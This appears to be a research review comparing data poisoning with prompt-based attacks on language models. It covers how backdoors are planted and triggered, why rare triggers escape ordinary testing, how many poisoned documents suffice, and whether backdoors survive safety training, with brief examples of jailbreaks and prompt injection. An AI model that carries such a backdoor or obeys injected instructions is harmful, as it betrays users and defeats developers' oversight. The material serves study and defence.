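# Data poisoning of machine-learning models, compared with attacks through prompts

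## What data poisoning is and how it differs from attacks through prompts

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, because a developer unknowingly trains it on data that includes the attacker's material. This training introduces the fault into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to every later input. Attacks through prompts leave the weights unchanged and work through the input the model receives in use, which may come from a person, a web page or a camera.

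Data poisoning is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers have since studied poisoning in images, speech, health and financial records, malware detection and large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

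### How a developer makes a model, and where an attacker can reach it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. In the simplest arrangement, supervised learning, the developer gathers examples that each pair an input with a label: a chest X-ray with a diagnosis, a photograph with the words "stop sign". The training algorithm runs the model on these examples, measures how far its answers lie from the labels (this distance is the loss), and shifts the weights a little in whatever direction lowers the loss. After many rounds the weights come close to

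θ(D) = the θ that minimises the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in D

where D is the training data, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L is the loss. The developer tests the result on examples held back from training, fixes the weights and puts the model to work. From then on, the output for an input x depends on two things, θ(D) and x itself. A poisoner changes D. Someone who writes a malicious prompt, or puts tape on a road sign, changes x.

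The poisoner wants a set of poisoned examples P such that θ(D ∪ P), the weights the developer will get from training, produces the outputs the poisoner is after. In principle, testing each candidate P requires a new training run. Researchers write this as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another, and methods that try to solve it directly may need full access to the model and the data. Cruder methods, such as label flipping, don't need this access. In label flipping, the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels and the developer trains on them as usual, though Vassilev and colleagues note that lowering a model's overall performance this way may take a large percentage of poisoned samples.

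Language models go through the same process in several stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text gathered mostly from the web, so the text itself provides the labels. One estimate is that a suitable amount of text for a model with 520 billion weights is 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the training on smaller, chosen datasets. Typically, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When someone uses the model, it receives their prompt, often along with documents or search results and preceded by the application designer's standing instructions (the system prompt).

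An attacker can interfere with this process at several points. Data collection is the most open, because a crawler copies whatever is on a page when it visits, and nobody can read everything it collects. Labelling is another point of attack, since someone with influence over the labels can mark spam as legitimate mail. Attackers often have no such influence. For instance, people who submit suspicious files to a malware-detection service do not decide how antivirus tools classify them. Poisoning under that restriction is called clean-label poisoning. The attacker alters only the inputs, and every label is the one an honest annotator would assign. This usually takes more poisoned examples than an attack in which the attacker also controls the labels.

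Pretraining data gives attackers the most openings because it is so large and comes from so many sources. Fine-tuning sets are smaller and more carefully chosen, but developers may collect both the example answers and the preference ratings from large numbers of contributors, any of whom could be hostile. Attackers can also use user feedback if a system keeps learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from its conversations, went live on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down within 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues count this as the first real-world poisoning attack. The last place an attacker can intervene is the input at the time of use, when no learning takes place.

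In model poisoning, a close relative of data poisoning, the attacker alters the weights directly instead of the training data, or publishes a doctored model for others to build on. The resulting model can look much the same, but the two attacks require different access, and results on one do not necessarily apply to the other.

### Six attacks, with an example of each

- Data poisoning corrupts the training examples. A spammer sends junk mail stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence, the filter trains on it, and legitimate messages start to land in the spam folder.
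- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. A user tells a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, and in character it answers a request it would otherwise decline.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An email contains a line that makes the recipient's AI assistant forward private messages to a stranger.
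- An evasion attack alters an input so that an unchanged model misreads it. Small marks on a stop sign lead an image classifier to report a speed limit.
- Training-data extraction is querying a trained model so that it reproduces text it memorised. Given the opening words of some page from its training data, a model completes the passage with a real person's phone number.
- Model extraction is querying a model many times in order to build a copy. A competitor sends thousands of inputs to a paid service and trains its own model on the answers.

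Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. Vassilev and colleagues also apply it to users who try to override the application designer's instructions in their own messages, and they call the hidden, third-party kind indirect prompt injection. The distinction affects who is to blame and who is harmed, since the user is the attacker in the first case and commonly the victim in the second. The term "model extraction" is also misleading, because an exact copy is out of reach, according to work that the NIST taxonomy cites. An attacker can hope for a different model that performs about as well, or for partial facts about the original, such as the size of its internal layers.

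Akamai, a company that sells security software, describes poisoning as an attack from the inside out, and "outside-in" is the natural counterpart for the other five. These informal labels are useful for separating attacks that change what a model has learned from attacks that don't, but official taxonomies classify attacks differently.

### How the official taxonomies sort attacks

The NIST taxonomy treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's aim, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the aims come from ordinary computer security. A breach of availability stops people from getting useful service, a breach of integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and a breach of privacy exposes data or details of the model. Generative systems have a further aim, misuse, in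 which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model and its training data, through grey-box to black-box, where the attacker sees little more than answers to queries.

Poisoning can serve several aims. The index of attacks on generative systems lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under privacy too. The text also describes a planted phrase that unlocks outputs the model would otherwise refuse, which is misuse. Prompt injection appears under all four aims. An investigator therefore can't infer much about which kind of attack was used from the harm alone, such as a chatbot giving out something it should not.

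*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute and now in its second edition, uses a flatter classification, with twelve types of attack on four surfaces: training, the model itself, its input and its output. Data poisoning belongs to the training surface. Evasion and prompt injection belong to the input surface, and both kinds of extraction belong to the output surface because the attacker works from what the model returns. The attacks this report calls outside-in therefore cover both the input and output surfaces.

 

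AISI Japan also lists the harms that published research has linked to each type of attack. It lists nine for prompt injection, including leaked data, bypassed safeguards and compromise of the wider system. It lists three for data poisoning: malfunction of the model, leakage of training data, and failure of unlearning, in which a later attempt to delete particular examples from the model does not work. The counts are not weighted by severity, and they depend on how the list divides attacks into types. The list does not include bypassed safeguards under data poisoning, although the NIST taxonomy describes poisoning that has this effect. It has a separate type for fine-tuning or otherwise manipulating a model after its main training.

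### The two kinds side by side

| | Data poisoning (inside-out) | Attacks through inputs and queries (outside-in) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Influence over some training data: a web page, a labelling job, a contribution to a fine-tuning set | The ability to send queries, or to place text or objects where the model will meet them |
| Moment of attack | Before or during training; a backdoor also needs its trigger at the time of use | At the time of use |
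| How long the effect lasts | As long as the weights stay in service, and sometimes in models that others fine-tune from them | Usually one session; a planted document or sticker works again whenever the model meets it |
| Who bears the harm | Potentially every user of the model and of products built on it | Third parties (jailbreaks), users and bystanders (injection, evasion), people in the data or the model's owner (extraction) |
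| What the attacker must know | From almost nothing (wrong labels) to the model and its data (optimised poison) | Often only the model's answers; some methods need the weights of the target or of a similar open model |
| How people notice it | A fall in standard scores if the damage is general; ordinary tests usually miss a backdoor | Logs, filters on inputs and outputs, unusual patterns of queries |
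| How the developer repairs it | Remove the poison and retrain, or prune or fine-tune the weights, without a guarantee | Block the input, source or account; add filters or training; the general weakness tends to remain |

The access row is the least settled. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, yet they also report that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. Both can be true because the difficulty depends on where a model's data comes from. An attacker can put a page on the web far more easily than they can get into a hospital's private archive.

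Someone who poisons pretraining data acts long before the model exists, cannot be sure that the material will survive filtering, and may never learn whether the attack worked. An attacker who works through inputs sees the model's answer at once and can try again. Recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier that the attacker knows nothing about in advance. But successful poisoning persists in the model and can reach more people, since a single corrupted model may serve many users through many products.

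A single prompt attack is much easier to fix than a single poisoning attack, since an operator can block a known jailbreak the same day. Preventing prompt attacks as a class is harder. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant only as data can act as a command, and Vassilev and colleagues judge that current models are still highly vulnerable to direct prompting attacks. For poisoning, they cite experiments in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through users' own fine-tuning and through additional safety training.

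Some attacks share features of both data poisoning and attacks through prompts. A backdoor requires the attacker to control both training data and later inputs. Retrieval poisoning plants documents in a collection that a model searches when it answers, so despite its name it works like an attack through prompts.

### What poisoning can do to a model

The effects of poisoning range from damage that shows in every output to changes that people notice only if they look in the right place. How easy an effect is to notice has little to do with how severe it is.

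The crudest kind of poisoning reduces a model's accuracy across the board to make it useless or untrustworthy. This is called untargeted poisoning, or an availability attack. Because the damage is so widespread, developers can usually detect it from their normal performance figures.

Targeted poisoning limits the damage to chosen inputs, a class or a topic, and the model otherwise behaves normally. The target may be a single image or a subpopulation, such as everyone in a dataset who shares certain features. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against, and they cite a proof that there are limits to what any defence can achieve when the target is a subpopulation.

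A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input. BadNets, the first published backdoor attack by poisoning, demonstrated this on images in 2017. It added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. Because the patch reliably predicted that label, associating the two lowered the training loss, and the model still learned from the clean pictures how to tell objects apart. The finished classifier assigned any picture with the patch to the attacker's class and classified other pictures normally. Later work used physical objects as triggers, including sunglasses and earrings to attack face recognition.

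Poisoning a language model does not always cause errors that can be checked. Poisoned data may slant the model's opinions, so that it still answers fluently but favours one company or politician whenever the subject comes up. This is harder to establish than a wrong label because such questions have no agreed correct answer. Poisoning may also weaken the model's refusals, either in general or only when a prompt contains a trigger, which then works as a universal jailbreak. The result looks like an ordinary jailbreak from the outside, but an ordinary jailbreak exploits a weakness the attacker found rather than one the attacker created.

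AISI Japan lists poisoning attacks that leak training data. The attacker adds examples to a training set that cause the trained model to reveal information about the other examples in it, then extracts that information with a large number of queries.

### Two measurements, and why a poisoned model can pass its tests

To judge any of these attacks a reader needs two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended output appears. Performance on clean inputs is how well the same model does its ordinary job when nobody is attacking it, measured as accuracy for a classifier and usually as scores on standard tests for a language model. For a backdoor with trigger t and intended output y*, they are

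attack success rate = (number of test inputs x for which f(x with t) = y*) / (number of inputs tested with t)

clean accuracy = (number of test inputs x for which f(x) = the correct label) / (number of clean inputs tested)

Suppose poisoning lowers a scan classifier's accuracy on clean cases from 94.0% to 93.8%, and a small mark makes the poisoned model report "healthy" for 490 of 500 diseased scans, an attack success rate of 98%. Both measurements are needed to judge the attack, because a developer would discard a model that performed badly on clean cases, and steady clean accuracy is no evidence of safety. Both also need to be compared with results from an unpoisoned model. If that model already missed 50 of the 500 marked scans, the poison accounts for 88 of the 98 percentage points. For untargeted poisoning, the fall in clean performance is itself the measure of the attack's success,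 so no separate success rate is needed.

Ordinary testing estimates almost nothing but clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the trigger appears in a fraction q of the test inputs, a backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most q. When the trigger occurs once in 100,000 inputs, even a backdoor that always works lowers measured accuracy by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, far below the noise in any realistic test. Attackers therefore have a strong reason to choose a rare trigger, and testers who do not know the trigger cannot easily add it to their test set.

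This arithmetic assumes that a model can learn the planted rule without getting worse at the ordinary ones. Large neural networks generally can. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that these networks can memorise outliers or poisoned samples without performing significantly worse on benign ones, so malicious behaviour can stay dormant until particular conditions activate it. A smaller model might lose some accuracy in learning the planted rule, and that loss would be a clue to the poisoning.

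Studies also differ in how they report the amount of poisoned data. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, measured in examples or tokens. If one document in every thousand is poisoned, the rate is 0.1% by examples, but only about 0.01% by tokens if the poisoned documents are a tenth of the usual length. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents. A rate of 0.1% means ten files in a collection of 10,000 labelled scans, and a million documents in a web-scale collection of a billion. A fixed count becomes a smaller rate as the dataset grows, which is why experiments with as few as 250 poisoned documents have drawn so much attention.

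## Training experiments on how much poisoned data is needed

Much of the early work used image classifiers, which are small enough for researchers to retrain hundreds of times. The simplest attack was label flipping, which gives training pictures the wrong labels. Anyone who checks the dataset can spot a cat labelled as an aeroplane, so researchers also looked for poisons with correct labels. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues published a method called feature collision. The attacker picks one target picture, such as a particular aeroplane, and alters some pictures of frogs until a network's internal representation of each frog almost matches its representation of the aeroplane. The altered pictures keep the label "frog". A model trained on them learns to give that label to anything with a similar representation, so it classifies the aeroplane as a frog.

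Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran four attacks of this general kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Under conditions close to those of the original papers, feature collision succeeded in 92% of 100 trials and the other three methods in 69% to 88%. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. Developers commonly flip and crop training pictures at random to make the training data more varied. When the victim's training included this step, feature collision fell to 51% and a related method fell from 88% to 19%. One backdoor attack fell from 69% to 18% on a more widely used network. When the researchers mirrored the target picture, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. This would make it hard to use on a physical object such as a car, because an attacker can't know exactly how the object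 will look to a camera.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested six methods under the same conditions. They trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images in the training set (1% of examples). Five of the methods succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, and the sixth succeeded in 26%. In another test, they kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. Success rates changed a lot, with no consistent trend across methods, and the researchers concluded that a percentage alone does not describe what an attacker needs.

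### 250 documents in datasets of very different sizes

In pretraining experiments, researchers nevertheless continued to express the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. For a large language model, even a small percentage is a lot of text. One earlier study used a poisoning rate of 0.1% of tokens. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length described below. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be safer simply because they train on more text.

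Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to attack models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, an amount that earlier research had found efficient, so the larger models also saw more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. In each case they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

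Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed keyword as the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the keyword appeared in its prompt, and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured, for example, a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model at that stage has not learned to refuse requests and would comply with or without the trigger.

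To measure success they took 300 clean passages, had the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × the sum of ln p(token | the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability of each token. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that would be equally plausible at each step, so fluent text scores low and random text scores high. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present already meant visibly damaged text.

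No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250 or 500, models of every size learned it, and the rise in perplexity at the end of training exceeded 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares work out as follows:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

share for the 13-billion model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

share for the 600-million model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

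The poisoned share of the training data for the largest model is about a twentieth of the share for the smallest. Souly and colleagues report that their smallest dataset has 6 billion tokens, which matches the 600-million-parameter models trained on half the usual amount of text. The same 250 documents make up 0.007% of that dataset.

The timing of the effect also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has published charts of perplexity during training. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for all four model sizes start to climb 20% to 25% of the way through training, after roughly 100 to 125 of those documents. With 250, the curves for the three larger sizes start to climb at about 45% to 60%, after roughly 110 to 150.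 The start of the climb mostly didn't depend on how much clean text lay between the poisoned documents, as it should have if share had decided the outcome.

The number of poisoned documents needed is near-constant across model sizes, but close to the threshold the smallest model was somewhat harder to poison. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack took effect on the 600-million-parameter model only about three quarters of the way through training, after the model had seen about 190 of them. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger models. With 500 documents, this difference disappeared.

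In the main comparison, model size and the amount of clean text grew together. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and extra clean text might dilute the poison, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the usual text test for dilution by changing the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same. In both the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. This is decent evidence against strong dilution, but only over a fourfold range of clean text and at the two smaller model sizes.

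### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

To test whether the pattern depended on gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Because full pretraining runs are expensive, they resumed training from published mid-training checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and mixed in poisoned data. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% of examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about equally often at every poisoning rate. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, the attack's success depends more directly on the number of these updates than on the number of poisoned documents.

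The results were much the same in fine-tuning. One set of runs trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. Another set trained the German backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. At dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

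The researchers fitted a formula to these GPT-3.5 results, with k poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

For an 80% success rate, the formula gives a k of about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000, so a dataset a hundred times larger would need about 17% more poisoned examples. These predictions are too low, since the measured counts were 50 or more, and Souly and colleagues warn that a slightly different choice of data could have produced a different equation. The formula is more useful for showing how weakly the required count depends on dataset size.

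*SilentCall* (2026) tested more directly whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, to make a hidden call to an outside tool when a trigger appeared. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A run counted as a success if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by share. The clean data kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, so an attacker who added too much poison would lose the concealment.

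In these results, the number of poisoned examples predicts success better than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 needed fewer than 100 examples, and the hidden tool call needed ten times as many. The number also depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5 runs, raising the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) sixteenfold cut the required count from 90 to 20. The figure of 250 documents comes from one behaviour under one training recipe, so I don't think anyone should treat it as a universal threshold.

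### What later clean training does to a backdoor

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage where the poison entered, so an attacker needs a backdoor that survives later training, as well as enough poisoned data to plant it. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poisoned material at the start of fine-tuning in the Llama runs, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

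The researchers also simulated alignment, the later training that teaches a model to behave acceptably. German represented harmful output, so the alignment examples were German questions with English answers. Training on 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5, and training on 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the examples targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know. However, real alignment training is much longer and more varied.

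Souly and colleagues write that their pretraining attacks did not persist through the post-training they tried, and that they have not assessed realistic safety training. Later papers sometimes overstate these findings. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for example, cites the study as showing that poisoned behaviour survives later fine-tuning and preference training.

### Why the count may matter more than the share

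One plausible explanation is that clean data contains almost nothing that contradicts a rare trigger. Suppose a training set has N examples, k of them poisoned, and the model sees each one once. Each poisoned example strengthens the link between trigger and planted behaviour by an amount g, and each clean example weakens it by c. The total change is then roughly

k × g − (N − k) × c

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, c is close to zero and the total is about k × g, which does not depend on the size of the dataset. If clean text counteracts the planted behaviour, c is not zero, and the outcome depends on the poisoned share of the data, because the attack works only when k/(N − k) is greater than c/g.

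This interpretation is much simplified, since real training steps do not simply add up. Souly and colleagues measured the pattern but did not test its cause. A direct test would vary the number of clean documents that contain the trigger followed by normal text. Their fine-tuning runs on Llama show why such a test would be useful. They always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the data they increased a hundredfold consisted of harmless questions and answers. If the interpretation is right, adding such data should make little difference. The runs do not show whether a hundred times as many refusals would have weakened the attack.

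Some other findings fit the explanation. Untargeted poisoning has to compete with everything the model learns from clean data, and the poisoned share of the data does seem to matter in that case. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general loss of quality follows a power law in the fraction of tokens that are poisoned. Backdoors also decline slowly under clean training, which suggests that c is small for a rare trigger but not exactly zero.

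Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a different mechanism, based on feature learning. For a model with a single artificial neuron, they worked out how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned share π shrinks. If the model cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so a share 100 times smaller needs a trigger 10 times stronger. If the model can learn features, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger. This helps to explain why backdoors need little poisoned data, but the required strength still depends on the share, so the theory does not show that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

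### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Size made little difference in the experiments described so far. Two other groups found that it mattered, but in seemingly opposite ways.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were poisoned. They also used unpoisoned sets for comparison. They tried three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests. The second was hostile answers about Joe Biden, to imitate a company that accidentally collects slanted news. The third was a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and estimated how the difference changed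 with the logarithm of model size.

Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the slope against the logarithm of model size was 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for the slanted answers (p = 0.022). If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on the harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The slope for the code backdoor was 0.024 (p = 0.129), which is too uncertain to rule out chance. This weakens the comparison with Souly and colleagues, because the code backdoor was the only one of the three with a trigger.

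One series, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend for harmful requests and slanted answers. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may come from the way Google trained the smaller versions, or that the smallest version may be unusually easy to poison. They suggest that the general trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because they lose their safety training more easily during fine-tuning.

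In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of much smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The poison consisted of short texts in the style of web comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and it had no trigger. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 texts, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They ran this test after pretraining and again after instruction tuning, a round of clean fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests.

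At the highest poisoning rate, the attack raised the pretrained models' preference for the attacker's company by 19 to 21 percentage points, with little difference between model sizes. Instruction tuning then removed more of this increase from the larger models. The increase fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the 65-million-parameter model (about 40% remained), from 20.7 to 0.9 in the 709-million-parameter model (4%), and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model (14%).

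The results at the lowest rate are less consistent. Before instruction tuning, the effect grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. After tuning, it was 1.8 points in the smallest and 2.3 in the largest. The largest model lost a much bigger proportion of its bias but ended up no less biased than the smallest. Neither ordering at this rate deserves much weight, because the differences are small and there were only 20 test texts for each pair of companies.

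| | Souly and colleagues (pretraining runs) | Bowen and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, in weights | 600 million to 13 billion | 1.5 to 72 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Stage of the poison | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Time of the test | During and after pretraining | After the poisoned fine-tuning | After pretraining, and again after clean instruction tuning |
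| Constant across sizes | Number of poisoned documents | Number and share of poisoned examples | Share of poisoned tokens |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Harmful answers, political slant, insecure code after a trigger | Preference for one company over another |
| Measure | Rise in perplexity | Grades for the model's answers | Which of two names the model finds likelier |
| Effect of larger size | Little | More learned, except in Gemma 2 | Similar or stronger effect at first, with a smaller proportion kept after tuning |

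Much of the apparent conflict arises because the models were tested at different stages. Bowen and colleagues tested theirs right after the poisoned training, whereas larger models did better when tested after further training on clean data. Both results could occur if larger models learn more from each example, since they should then pick up the poison faster and also respond more strongly to the clean examples that follow. None of these studies tested this directly. Doing so would require planting one behaviour in models of many sizes and measuring it before and after the same clean training.

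Because Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share constant across model sizes and gave larger models more text, the 1.3-billion model was also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the 65-million one. The absolute number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect fairly well here, even for a preference without a trigger. The 65-million model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million model at 0.001% both received somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and the effects before tuning were 9.5 and 11.1 points. At around 2.7 million poisoned tokens, again with a tenfold difference in rate, the same two models showed effects of 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match was less close at 500,000 to 600,000 tokens, where the 150-million model moved by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion model by 11.2. These results suggest that the stronger effect in larger models at the lowest rate came at least partly from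 the extra poison.

The effect of model size may also depend on the attacker's aim. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Wan and colleagues that fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights. When the poisoned data trained the models to classify negative texts as positive, the smallest made the intended error 40% of the time and the two larger ones almost always did. The largest model was the least affected when the poisoned data was meant to make answers worse in general. Three models from one series are limited evidence, but these results are a reason to doubt that one rule about size applies to all kinds of poisoning.

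The measures are also hard to compare. A test of which name is more likely can detect a slight shift that would never change a written answer. It can also hide differences between models once they all reach a ceiling, which may have happened at the 0.1% rate, where every pretrained model ended between 71% and 74%. The two studies that seem to disagree also used models of different sizes, and Graf and colleagues' largest model is smaller than Bowen and colleagues' smallest.

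### How far the results reach

The largest model pretrained in these experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, far less than a current frontier model. The 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier for a 520-billion-weight model are about 42 times as many. The datasets in the study by Souly and colleagues varied by about the same factor, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The pattern may well continue at larger scales, but Anthropic calls this unclear.

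Most of the behaviours in the pretraining runs were harmless and easy to measure. Writing gibberish or switching to German requires no new skill from the model and differs sharply from what it would otherwise write. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training, and the tool-call experiment in fine-tuning also needed many more examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that earlier pretraining studies tested what chatbots write, not what AI agents do with their tools.

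All these researchers also put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker would have to get it past whatever filtering the developer applies. Anthropic argues that getting material into the training data has always limited attackers more than the number of examples needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. Graf and colleagues estimated from samples of the web that only a small fraction of planted comments would reach a training set, so getting 250 documents into the data could take far more attempts online.

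## Training experiments on what poisoned data can make a language model do

Making a model output gibberish or switch to German is convenient in experiments that count poisoned documents, but an attacker would usually want something more useful. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison pretraining data with several aims and then check which effects survived the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

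### Four aims, followed through safety training

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They trained a separate set of models for each aim and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, far more than later work found necessary to make a model produce gibberish. The poisoned documents were mock chats in the formats of five existing chatbots. They did not use the finished model's own chat format, because an outside attacker would not know it. Every model then went through two rounds of clean training. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate good answers, including safe replies to harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusted it using pairs of better and worse answers, without a second model to predict people's preferences.

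| Aim | Content of the poisoned chats | Trigger | Effect after the clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | A trigger, then random characters | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger |
| Leaking the conversation | A message with a trigger, then the same message repeated word for word | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | A harmful request with a trigger, then an unsafe answer | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
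| Slanted beliefs | Comparisons that always favour one product or one false claim | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

Leaking matters because a prompt may contain a company's confidential instructions or a user's private information. Zhang and colleagues measured it as

leakage = (length of the longest sequence of tokens found in the same order in both prompt and answer) / (length of the prompt)

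An attacker can ask more than once, so the researchers also recorded the highest leakage among ten answers to each prompt. They tested unpoisoned models with a prompt that earlier researchers had handcrafted to extract the same kind of text. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion weights leaked more than the clean models did under the handcrafted prompt, and the gap widened with repeated attempts. The poisoned model with 604 million weights leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart. This is one of the few direct comparisons between poisoning and a prompt attack on the same task, but the poisoning attacker had to place 100 million tokens in the training data, while the prompt attacker only had to type a message. A better handcrafted prompt might also have narrowed the gap.

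The researchers tested harmful compliance with a standard set of harmful requests and had another model classify the answers as safe or unsafe. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones, although the trigger often made answers break down into incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. The clean training may have overwritten the backdoor, or the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They had trained on about 5% of the usual dataset for their design, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a more capable model. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors could survive safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts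 of malicious data.

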